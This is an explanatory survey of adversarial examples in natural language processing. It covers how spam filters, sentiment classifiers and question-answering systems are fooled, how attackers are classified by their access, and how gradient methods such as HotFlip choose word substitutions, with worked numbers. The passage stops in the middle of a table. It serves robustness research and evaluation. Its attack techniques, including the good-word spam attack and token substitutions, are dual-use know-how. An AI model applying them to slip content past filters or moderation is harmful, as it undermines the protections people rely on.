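# Adversarial examples in natural language processing: what the attacker knows and how reliable text models are

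## Adversarial examples in text and how they are measured

An adversarial example in natural language processing is a text altered so that a neural network gives the wrong output, even though the correct output has not changed. The alteration is usually small, such as a misspelling, a synonym or a reordered clause. Researchers first described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, date the work on text to 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked systems that answer questions about a passage. Attacks soon followed on translation systems, sentiment classifiers and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

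*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. A sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence, although the sentence still praised the actor.

### From a text to a label

Most published attacks target classifiers, programs that assign each text to one class from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, spam or not spam. A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. The network's layers combine these embeddings and output one score per class, and a last step turns the scores into confidences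 that add up to 1. The class with the highest confidence is the label.

A classifier might give the ten-word film review "It is slow in places, but the acting is superb" a confidence of 0.91 for positive and 0.09 for negative. It would then correctly label the review positive. The review and every confidence in the table below are invented for illustration.

| Version of the review | Edit | Confidence in "positive" | Label | Adversarial example? |
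|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is slow in places, but the acting is superb. | none | 0.91 | positive | no |
| It is slow in places, but the acting is supreb. | two letters swapped | 0.57 | positive | no |
| It is slow in places, but the acting is terrific. | one synonym | 0.68 | positive | no |
| It is sluggish in places, but the acting is superb. | one synonym | 0.79 | positive | no |
| It is sluggish in places, but the acting is terrific. | two synonyms | 0.43 | negative | yes |
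| The acting is superb, though it is slow in places. | clauses reordered | 0.86 | positive | no |
| It is slow in places, but the acting is dreadful. | one word, opposite meaning | 0.03 | negative | no, because negative is now correct |

In a two-class model, the predicted label changes only when the confidence crosses 0.5, but almost every edit changes the confidence. An attacker who can see the confidence can therefore learn even from edits that don't change the label.

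### The definition

Write f for the classifier, x for a text that it labels correctly, and y for the correct label, so that f(x) = y. Write S(x) for the permitted set: all the altered versions of x that the rules of the attack allow. An adversarial example is a text x′ that meets three conditions:

1. x′ belongs to S(x);
2. f(x′) ≠ y;
3. the correct label of x′ is still y.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the permitted set S(x) using a transformation T, which turns the original text x into candidate texts, and constraints C₁, …, Cₘ, which are yes-or-no tests that compare a candidate with the original. S(x) contains the candidates that pass every test: S(x) = {T(x) : Cⱼ(x, T(x)) is true for all j}.

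A computer can check the first two conditions. The third depends on the language and the task, and researchers almost always assume it holds. Yoo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The usual justification is that the constraints preserve meaning and that texts with the same meaning have the same correct label. That inference mostly holds, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception. If the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The last row of the table shows the more common failure, in which the substitution changes the meaning. Loose constraints might let "dreadful" replace "superb", and a count that didn't check whether the correct label had changed would then score the classifier's correct answer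 as a successful attack.

### Why text is not like images

For images the definition looks simpler. The attacker adds a small quantity δ to the pixels, so that x′ = x + δ, and keeps the distance between x and x′ below a limit ε. If ε is small enough, nobody can see the difference, and there is little doubt that the correct label is unchanged. In a well-known demonstration, adding a little noise to a picture of a pig made a classifier label it an airliner, although the two pictures looked identical to people.

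Small continuous changes to an input don't carry over directly to text because words are discrete. There is no text one-hundredth of the way from "superb" to "terrific". An attacker with access to the model's internals can add a small δ to a word's embedding, but the resulting point generally doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker must then replace it with the embedding of a real word, and the nearest one may mean something else. Embeddings can even place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, because the two words appear in similar sentences.

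Readers can also notice visible edits, and a spellchecker may undo some of them before the text reaches the model. One small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting a negation changes a sentence's sentiment, whereas altering single pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

So researchers had to replace "indistinguishable" with a weaker requirement. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* groups the replacements into two standards: visual similarity, where the altered text must look much like the original, perhaps with a few plausible typos, and semantic similarity, where it must mean the same, as a paraphrase does. An attack can satisfy either standard and badly fail the other, so a claim that a model is "robust" needs to state which standard it refers to.

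### The four parts of an attack

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) survey the field in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, using a scheme from the TextAttack software library. In this scheme, an attack consists of a goal, a set of transformations, a set of constraints and a search method, and many attacks that appeared under separate names differ in only one of the four.

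The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. With only two classes, the two goals are the same. When a system outputs text, the goals can vary more. An attacker may want to degrade a translation as far as possible, change every word of it, or force a chosen word into it. Roth and colleagues describe an attack of the last kind on an English-to-German system. The system translated "Save me it's over 100F" correctly, but when the attacker changed 100F to 102F, the German text gave the temperature as 22C. The attack reached its goal, but a requirement that edits preserve meaning would have ruled it out because the edit changed the temperature in the original sentence.

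Transformations are the edits that the attacker may try. Character-level edits include swapped letters, keyboard slips ("axhieve" for "achieve"), digits in place of letters, look-alike symbols and invisible characters. The usual word-level edit is a synonym, which the attacker takes from a dictionary, from words with nearby embeddings, or from a language model that fills in a blank. Dictionary synonyms often don't match the word's sense in the text. A language model takes the context into account, but it is slower. Larger edits replace a phrase or reword a whole sentence. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) classes the vast majority of existing attacks as token-by-token edits and contrasts them with generative attacks, in which the attacker trains a model to write the altered text.

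Constraints then rule out unacceptable candidates. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate violations of each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar, and adding many stray symbols breaks the limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but it breaks the fourth constraint because it would make a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the use. A plagiarist needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document does not care if readers notice the edits, because the readers are complicit.

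The search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. It is needed because S(x) is usually enormous. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. The ten-word film review, with five synonyms per word, has 60,466,175. Allowing at most two words to change cuts the number to 1,175. A greedy search makes the most damaging single change, keeps it, and looks for the next. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones.

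The table breaks down four attacks in this way, as the TextAttack library implements them. Besides following the constraints shown, each implementation leaves very common words such as "the" and "is" unchanged.

| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | any wrong label, or a chosen one | insert, delete, swap or replace characters | limit on the number of character edits | greedy, most important words first |
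| TextFooler | any wrong label | swap a word for a neighbour in an embedding space adjusted to group synonyms | closeness of the two words, same part of speech, similarity of the whole text | greedy, most important words first |
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | any wrong label | same as TextFooler | share of words changed, closeness of the two words, fluency under a language model | genetic algorithm |
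| Morpheus | lowest translation quality | change a word's inflection | none further | greedy |

TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues have the same goal and transformation but different constraints and search methods. If one succeeds more often, the cause may be a better search or looser constraints.

### What the numbers measure

Suppose that a classifier answers 90 of 100 test texts correctly. An attack gets nothing to do on the other ten, which are wrong already. It finds adversarial examples for 45 of the 90. The attack success rate is the share of correctly answered texts that the attack flips: 45/90, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the model still answers correctly afterwards: 45/100, or 45%. The two are linked by a simple formula:

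accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. TextAttack's documentation reports a real run of DeepWordBug against a small recurrent network on 200 film reviews. The network classified 157 correctly before the attack (78.5%). The attack flipped 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%, and left 29 correct, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%.

Either figure can be misleading unless the original accuracy is reported with it. A classifier that starts at 60% accuracy and loses a fifth of its correct answers ends at 48%, which is higher than the final accuracy of the classifier in the example, even though it started much lower.

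Other measures describe what an attack needs to succeed. The perturbation rate is the share of words changed, which is 20% (two words in ten) for the adversarial version of the film review. In the DeepWordBug run it averaged 15.5%, or about three words in a review of average length. The query count is the number of texts the attacker submits to the model. Working down the rows of the film-review table would take five queries, counting the original, while the DeepWordBug run averaged 32.7.

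Embedding similarity is meant to measure how much of the original text's meaning survives the attack, though it may not match a human reader's judgment. A separate model turns each of the two texts into a single embedding, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Many attacks require a minimum score, but the minimum varies widely. The TextAttack library's version of the BAE attack requires about 0.94, while its version of BERT-Attack requires 0.2.

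Roth and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across attacks with different constraints, and experiments by Yoo and colleagues show how much those constraints matter. They ran the same greedy search against the same model, a version of the language model BERT that they had trained on Yelp reviews, and changed only the rules for which word substitutions were allowed. With synonyms from an embedding space and the strictest checks, the attack succeeded on 39.5% of texts. With synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and somewhat different checks, it succeeded on 63.2%. With synonyms from HowNet, another lexical database, it succeeded on 93.2%.

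Accuracy under attack depends on both the model and the attack. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues report a network with 77.3% accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% under an attack that imitates typing errors in a few words, to 23.5% under DeepWordBug and to 2.2% under TextFooler.

People usually want to know worst-case accuracy, the share of texts that the model answers correctly for every version in S(x). An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because each adversarial example proves that one text is vulnerable, but a failed search does not prove that a text is safe. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on Yelp texts using the same WordNet synonyms. A greedy search that ranks words by importance flipped 54.3% of the texts, at 238 queries each on average. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a whole population of candidates through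 the permitted set, flipped 74.9%, at 28,971 queries each. The greedy search therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a fifth of the texts.

In the example of 100 texts, an exhaustive check might show that 15 of the 45 texts still classified correctly after the attack also have a version in S(x) that the model misclassifies. Worst-case accuracy would then be 30%, below the 45% under attack and the 90% on the original texts. That ordering always holds, provided S(x) contains only texts whose correct label is unchanged.

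### Why this became a question of reliability

*Improving the Reliability of Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Alshemali and Kalita, 2020) reviews attacks and defences in terms of reliability, and describes adversarial examples as one of the main obstacles to using neural networks where safety is at stake. Adversarial examples matter for reliability even when there is no attacker, although security is the more obvious heading because someone has to search for these inputs. Test accuracy is an average over only the texts in the test set. The film review counts as one correct answer, and the test does not measure how the model handles the 60 million other ways of wording it, many of which another reviewer might just as well have written.

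A model can therefore be accurate on the average input and still fail on a slightly altered version of almost every input, as the network that fell from 77.3% to 2.2% nearly does. How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from. A spam filter or a content moderation system faces people who will try one wording after another until something gets through, so worst-case accuracy is close to the relevant standard. A company that sorts customer feedback has no such opponent, so how often the wordings that cause errors occur matters more than whether they exist. Roth and colleagues complain that the attack scenarios most papers assume do not match those that deployed systems face.

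## How attackers are classified by what they know

The earliest published attacks on text classifiers targeted spam filters. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first to 2004. That early work assumed the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they compared spammers who could test messages on the filter with those who could not.

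They trained two common kinds of spam filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on about half a million Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both give every word a weight, add up the weights in a message, and block the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by adding "good words", which occur mostly in legitimate email. The message is still spam, so it is an adversarial example if the filter lets it through.

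A passive spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which "good words" will help a message get past the filter. Random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam worked much better. An active spammer can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The active attack starts from a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer version of the attack also finds the strongest good words.

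The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Spammer | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The passive figures somewhat overstate how well an attacker without feedback would do. Lowd and Meek tried four word lists, and the one that needed 112 words against naive Bayes needed 735 against maximum entropy. A spammer without feedback would not know which list to use. Maximum entropy also holds up better than naive Bayes against the passive spammer but worse against the active one. A claim that one filter is more robust than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker can learn.

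### What the attacker knows about the system

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four items, θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data. X is the set of features the classifier uses, such as the words a spam filter counts. f is the learning algorithm, including the quantity it minimises during training, and w is the parameters learned in training. A hat over an item means the attacker has had to build or guess a substitute for it.

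- **Perfect knowledge**, (D, X, f, w), is their white-box case. The attacker has everything.
- **Limited knowledge** is their grey-box case, typically (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, and trains a stand-in classifier on it. If the algorithm is unknown too, f becomes f̂.
- **Zero knowledge**, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), is their black-box case. The attacker may still be able to send inputs and see the results.

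Biggio and Roli add that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some idea of which edits could matter. In their example, adding code that never executes cannot affect the verdict of a malware detector that works by running a program and monitoring its behaviour. Similarly, changing capital letters in a text has no effect on a model that converts everything to lower case.

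*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025) sets out the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all about the ML system", but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks cover "adversarial knowledge between black-box and white-box attacks". The taxonomy divides black-box attacks by whether a query returns the model's confidence scores (score-based attacks) or only the predicted label (decision-based attacks, here called label-only).

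Definitions of grey-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box, vary. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows the kind of model but not its training data. Elsewhere the term means the reverse, an attacker who knows the training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues classify attackers as grey-box if they know any of the training data, the architecture without the parameters, or the model's raw output scores. NIST, however, classifies an attacker who sees only those scores as black-box. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) has no middle category and sorts attacks by access to the parameters.

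*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, criticises researchers for giving terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" too many meanings. Instead of using these labels, it lists what the attacker may have, which takes more words but is much harder to misread. The list covers the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness used at test time, and query access, including the type of output returned.

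### What each query returns

For text attacks, the most useful dividing line is the feedback that guides the search.

| Level | What the attacker holds | What each query returns | Search this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | architecture and parameters | every internal number, on the attacker's own machine | follow the gradient towards damaging edits |
| Score-based | knowledge of the task | the confidence in each answer | keep the edits that lower confidence in the correct answer |
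| Label-only | knowledge of the task | the chosen answer | find any edit that changes the answer, then make it smaller |
| No access | knowledge of the task, perhaps a substitute model | nothing | prepare examples elsewhere and hope that they transfer |

Grey-box knowledge has no separate row because an attacker can have it at any of the last three levels. For example, an attacker who knows the target's architecture can build a substitute model that resembles it more closely, whether or not they can query the target.

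The film review example shows how much the feedback matters. Replacing "superb" with "terrific" lowered the model's confidence, as did replacing "slow" with "sluggish", but neither edit alone changed the label. A score-based attacker sees that both edits help and combines them, which makes the model give the wrong label. A label-only attacker sees "positive" after each edit and learns only that neither is enough by itself.

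### What the attacker may do, and what it knows about the defence

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability, which is what they can do to the input and how often. Biggio and Roli keep the two apart, as does the NIST taxonomy, which lists query access as a capability. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) combines them by defining a grey-box attacker as one who knows some details of the system and can interact with it only in limited ways.

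The query budget is the capability that varies most among attackers. Lowd and Meek weigh the number of queries against what the attacker stands to gain. A spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter can reasonably send 100,000 test messages, but if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 may be too many. A white-box attacker has no such limit because they can query their own copy of the model.

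Attackers also differ in which part of the input they control. A spammer writes the whole email. Someone who plants a misleading sentence on a web page controls part of what a question-answering system reads, but not the question. Attackers also don't always have to start from a given text and hide their changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports that a search found no compelling example of a real system where the attacker's edits had to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often benefit from subtle edits, but if those fail they can make cruder ones or start from a different input.

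Knowledge of the defence needs its own entry. If a company puts a spellchecker in front of the film-review classifier, an attacker who has all the classifier's parameters but doesn't know about the spellchecker might waste effort on "supreb", which the spellchecker would correct. An attacker who knows about it would use synonyms instead. The standard terms treat this knowledge inconsistently. NIST includes it in its white-box definition, whereas *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as someone who doesn't even know whether a defence exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "zero-knowledge" for an attacker unaware of the defence, which is not what Biggio and Roli mean by the term. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that attacker, and call resistance to it a bare minimum.

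### Why more knowledge never weakens the best attack

Suppose attackers A and B may make the same edits and send the same number of queries, and B learns everything that A learns plus something more. B can carry out any plan open to A by ignoring the surplus. Write Π_A and Π_B for the sets of plans open to each, and v(π) for the success rate of plan π. Every plan in Π_A is also in Π_B, so

max v(π) over Π_B ≥ max v(π) over Π_A.

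The same reasoning applies at every level of the table. An attacker who has the parameters can compute the confidences, one who sees the confidences can read off the label, and one who sees the label can ignore it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) makes this argument against the developers of Sabre, an image defence, who had ruled gradient-free attacks out of scope. It says that "any attacker who can compute gradients can just throw away the gradient".

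The argument applies only when one attacker's knowledge contains the other's. An attacker who knows the training data and one who knows the architecture each lack something the other has, so neither will necessarily do better. In the spellchecker example, an attacker who has the classifier's parameters but cannot query the deployed system may do worse than one who can query it and see only labels, because those labels also reflect the spellchecker's effect.

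In text, the inequality can also become an equality, because the permitted set S(x) is usually finite. A label-only attacker with an unlimited query budget could try every version of a text and would find an adversarial example if one existed. At a thousand queries a second, trying all 60 million versions of the film review would take about 17 hours, or just over a second with at most two words changed. For a fixed model and a fixed permitted set, extra knowledge therefore reduces the number of queries needed to find adversarial examples but doesn't create new ones. The exception is an attacker with no access to the model, who can't check any guesses.

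Published success rates don't always follow this order, because they measure particular attacks and not the best possible ones. A poorly designed white-box attack can succeed less often than a well-designed score-based attack. Some defences cause this through gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls a model obscure to an attack if the model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. In the earlier example of 100 texts, obscurity accounts for the 15-point gap between accuracy under attack and worst-case accuracy.

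Biggio and Roli recount a case where researchers mistook obscurity for robustness. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy fooled it on only 0.025% of the files. They suggested that the detector's complex, nonlinear form made it robust, but the strategy was suited to simpler, linear detectors. Gradient-based attacks worked well against nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used one to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

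### One task at three levels of access

The 2017 attacks on question-answering systems allow a comparison of access levels on a single task. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their attacks add text to the end of the paragraph without changing the question. In one example, the system correctly answered John Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," the system answered Jeff Dean, although the correct answer had not changed.

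AddSent, their main attack, builds such sentences in four steps. It first changes the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Then it picks a fake answer of the right type. Next, about 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Finally, paid workers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that conflicts with the true answer. AddSent tries each of the remaining versions, up to five, on the target model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer, so the attacker needs a few queries and sees only the model's answers.

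AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random and never queries the model.

AddAny needs the model's probabilities because most single-word changes don't alter the model's answer. It starts with ten random common words, then goes through the positions one at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each. It keeps whichever word most reduces the model's expected score, calculated from its probabilities for the possible answers. This can take thousands of queries per question. A variant called AddCommon searches in the same way but uses only common words.

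Jia and Liang measured performance with the F1 score, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares words with the correct one. The table shows the average score over four versions of two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Added text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | none | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | nothing | one approved sentence | 43.4 |
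| AddSent | answers to a few queries | one approved sentence | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | probabilities, over many queries | ten common words | 46.1 |
| AddAny | probabilities, over many queries | ten words, including words from the question | 6.7 |

AddOneSent, AddSent and AddAny do progressively more damage as their access increases, but AddAny may also add gibberish, so its lead over AddSent comes from looser constraints as well as better feedback. Constraints matter so much that AddCommon, which has the same access as AddAny, does less damage than AddOneSent, which has none. AddOneSent and AddSent give the clearest measure of the effect of access because they draw on the same approved sentences and differ only in a few queries. Across all sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested with both, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 46.6 with AddOneSent and to 36.4 with AddSent, so about three-quarters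 of AddSent's damage required no access to the model.

People did much better: their F1 score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on the AddOneSent paragraphs and to 79.5 on AddSent. Jia and Liang attributed much of the AddSent drop to unrelated mistakes, since taking the worst of up to five attempts gives a person more chances to make one. The model scores are for systems from 2017 and don't indicate how current language models would do on the same paragraphs.

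### Which attacker to test against

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and should stay safe even if stolen by the enemy. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to defences against adversarial examples, saying that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. Fresh random choices for each input can meet these conditions, but a fixed list of trigger words in a spam filter would not, because spammers could discover the words by testing messages, much as Lowd and Meek's active attack does.

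Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't forbid secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes using secrecy as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from using it as one measure among many.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, prove in a game-theoretic model that secrecy can make a system less safe. Well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine for flaws. Closed systems take more effort to examine, and malicious hackers are more willing to make that effort because they usually gain more from a flaw. With enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result assumes that flaws found by well-meaning hackers get fixed. That assumption suits software bugs better than text classifiers, where correcting the response to one adversarial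 example may leave thousands of others in place.

Other researchers object that this standard prepares defenders for attackers they rarely meet. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack deployed systems use simple tactics. In one of their cases, summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the image classifier in a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system.

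Raff and colleagues quantify the objection by calculating how much accuracy a robust model can lose and still be worth using. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by using a robust model. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than others, and that all errors are equally harmful. The two models then do equally well when z = A × p. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal harm matters a great deal. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as any other error, the robust model can lose 8.7 points of accuracy, instead of 0.95, and still do as well as the ordinary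 one.

Evidence about current attackers is also weak evidence about future ones, because attackers adapt when a defence starts to work. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers first misspelled suspicious words, then put their text into images, and then added noise to the images once filters could extract the text.

Much of the disagreement comes from testing for different purposes. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam detector whose attackers have no direct access to the model needs a different evaluation from a test of worst-case robustness. A company deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know what its likely attackers can do. But a claim that a model is reliable for every input in S(x) must be tested against the best-informed attacker, because a weaker one may miss inputs on which the model fails. This applies even if nobody is attacking the model. Carlini and colleagues point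 out that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a developer with full access to the model can search for it directly.

### Open weights and commercial interfaces

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. An attacker who does so can compute the model's gradients, read the confidence it assigns to every output, and run as many queries as the hardware allows. Developers often release the parameters without the training data. NIST would then class this attacker as grey-box, even though the attacker can use every gradient-based attack. A company that builds a product on such a model may train it further or add filters, so the attacker has a model similar to the target, not an exact copy.

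When a model is offered through a commercial interface, its parameters stay on the provider's servers. Vassilev and colleagues describe cloud services that answer queries with labels or confidences and don't reveal how the model was trained. For a language model, the attacker's level of access depends on whether the interface returns token probabilities. Suppose a language model classifies reviews by writing "positive" or "negative". Score-based attacks are possible if the interface also returns the probability of each word, but if it returns only the text, the attacker has label-only access. Providers differ in what they return, and one provider may offer probabilities for some models but not others, so a claim about "black-box access" to a commercial model should name the model, the date and the output returned.

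An attacker can sometimes estimate the probabilities even when the system withholds them, because language models often choose their words at random, in proportion to those probabilities. The attacker could submit the film review 100 times and count the answers. If 91 were "positive", the estimate would be 0.91, with a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100), or about 0.03. Submitting the version with "sluggish" 100 times would usually be enough to distinguish its probability of 0.79 from the original's 0.91. The attacker would need 200 queries to estimate what a score-based interface gives in two. If the system always returns the most probable answer, repeating a query provides no new information.

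Users of a finished product often see even less than the model's interface returns. A spammer with an account at the email provider can check whether a test message reached the inbox, as Lowd and Meek's active spammer could, but one without an account may not be able to.

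## White-box attacks: searching with the model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate how a change anywhere in the input would affect the model's error. A forward pass runs the text through the network and produces the model's confidence in each label. The loss J is a number that rises as confidence in the correct label falls. A backward pass starts from J and computes its gradient with respect to each token's embedding. For the film review, the gradient at "superb" gives the direction to move that word's embedding to make the label "positive" less likely.

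That direction usually leads to a point that matches no word, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens leaves a space of several hundred dimensions almost empty. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest real token consistently fails. The optimised embeddings worked, but the nearest tokens were too far away to preserve the effect. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an optimised embedding, used to make a model get multiplication problems wrong, that also lay relatively far from any real token.

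Successful attacks therefore take real words into account during the search. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), a year before the attacks on question answering. They attacked a film-review classifier built on a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The gradient shows whether each of the 128 numbers should go up or down. The attack replaces the current word with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from it in the directions that best match the gradient's, then moves on to another word until the label changes.

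The attack changed the network's classification of all 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. But it had no constraints on meaning or grammar. It turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The reviews also came from the training set, on which the network was 100% accurate, compared with 78.2% on new reviews. The experiment showed that gradients could guide a search through words, but it did not show that readers would accept the altered reviews.

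### HotFlip: estimating every replacement at once

Choosing a replacement word by matching the gradient's signs ignores the gradient's size and the distance to the new word. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used both to estimate how much each replacement would raise the loss.

Suppose the attacker wants to replace token a with token b and leave the rest of the text alone. Write e_a and e_b for the two embeddings and g for the gradient of the loss at e_a. Near e_a the loss is roughly a straight slope, so

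J(e_b) ≈ J(e_a) + (e_b − e_a) · g.

The estimated change in the loss is therefore (e_b − e_a) · g. Ebrahimi and colleagues derive it from one-hot vectors, which represent a token by a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b changes the entry x_a from 1 to 0 and the entry x_b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. The model gets a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings, so ∂J/∂x_b = e_b · g and ∂J/∂x_a = e_a · g, and the difference is again (e_b − e_a) · g.

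As a two-dimensional example, let e_a = (1, 0) and g = (−0.4, 0.9), with candidates b at (0, 1) and c at (0.5, 0.5).

- For b, the jump is (−1, 1), and the estimate is (−1)(−0.4) + (1)(0.9) = 1.3.
- For c, the jump is (−0.5, 0.5), and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65.

Papernot and colleagues' rule could not choose between these candidates, because both jumps have the same signs. HotFlip ranks b first.

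The film review has 47 characters, so an alphabet of 70 allows 3,243 single-character changes. Testing each would take 3,243 forward passes, but HotFlip ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. The saving is larger for words, since ten positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 give about 300,000 possible replacements. Later papers use the same shortcut for quite different purposes. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents planted in a collection that a language model searches, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to alter a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it.

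But the estimate is accurate only near e_a, and b is far away. Candidate c lies halfway between a and b. Suppose the actual change in loss at a fraction t of the way from a to b is 1.3t − 1.2t². The slope at the start is 1.3, as the gradient implies, but the curve flattens and then falls.

| Candidate | Fraction of the way to b | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
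| b | 1 | 1.30 | 0.10 |

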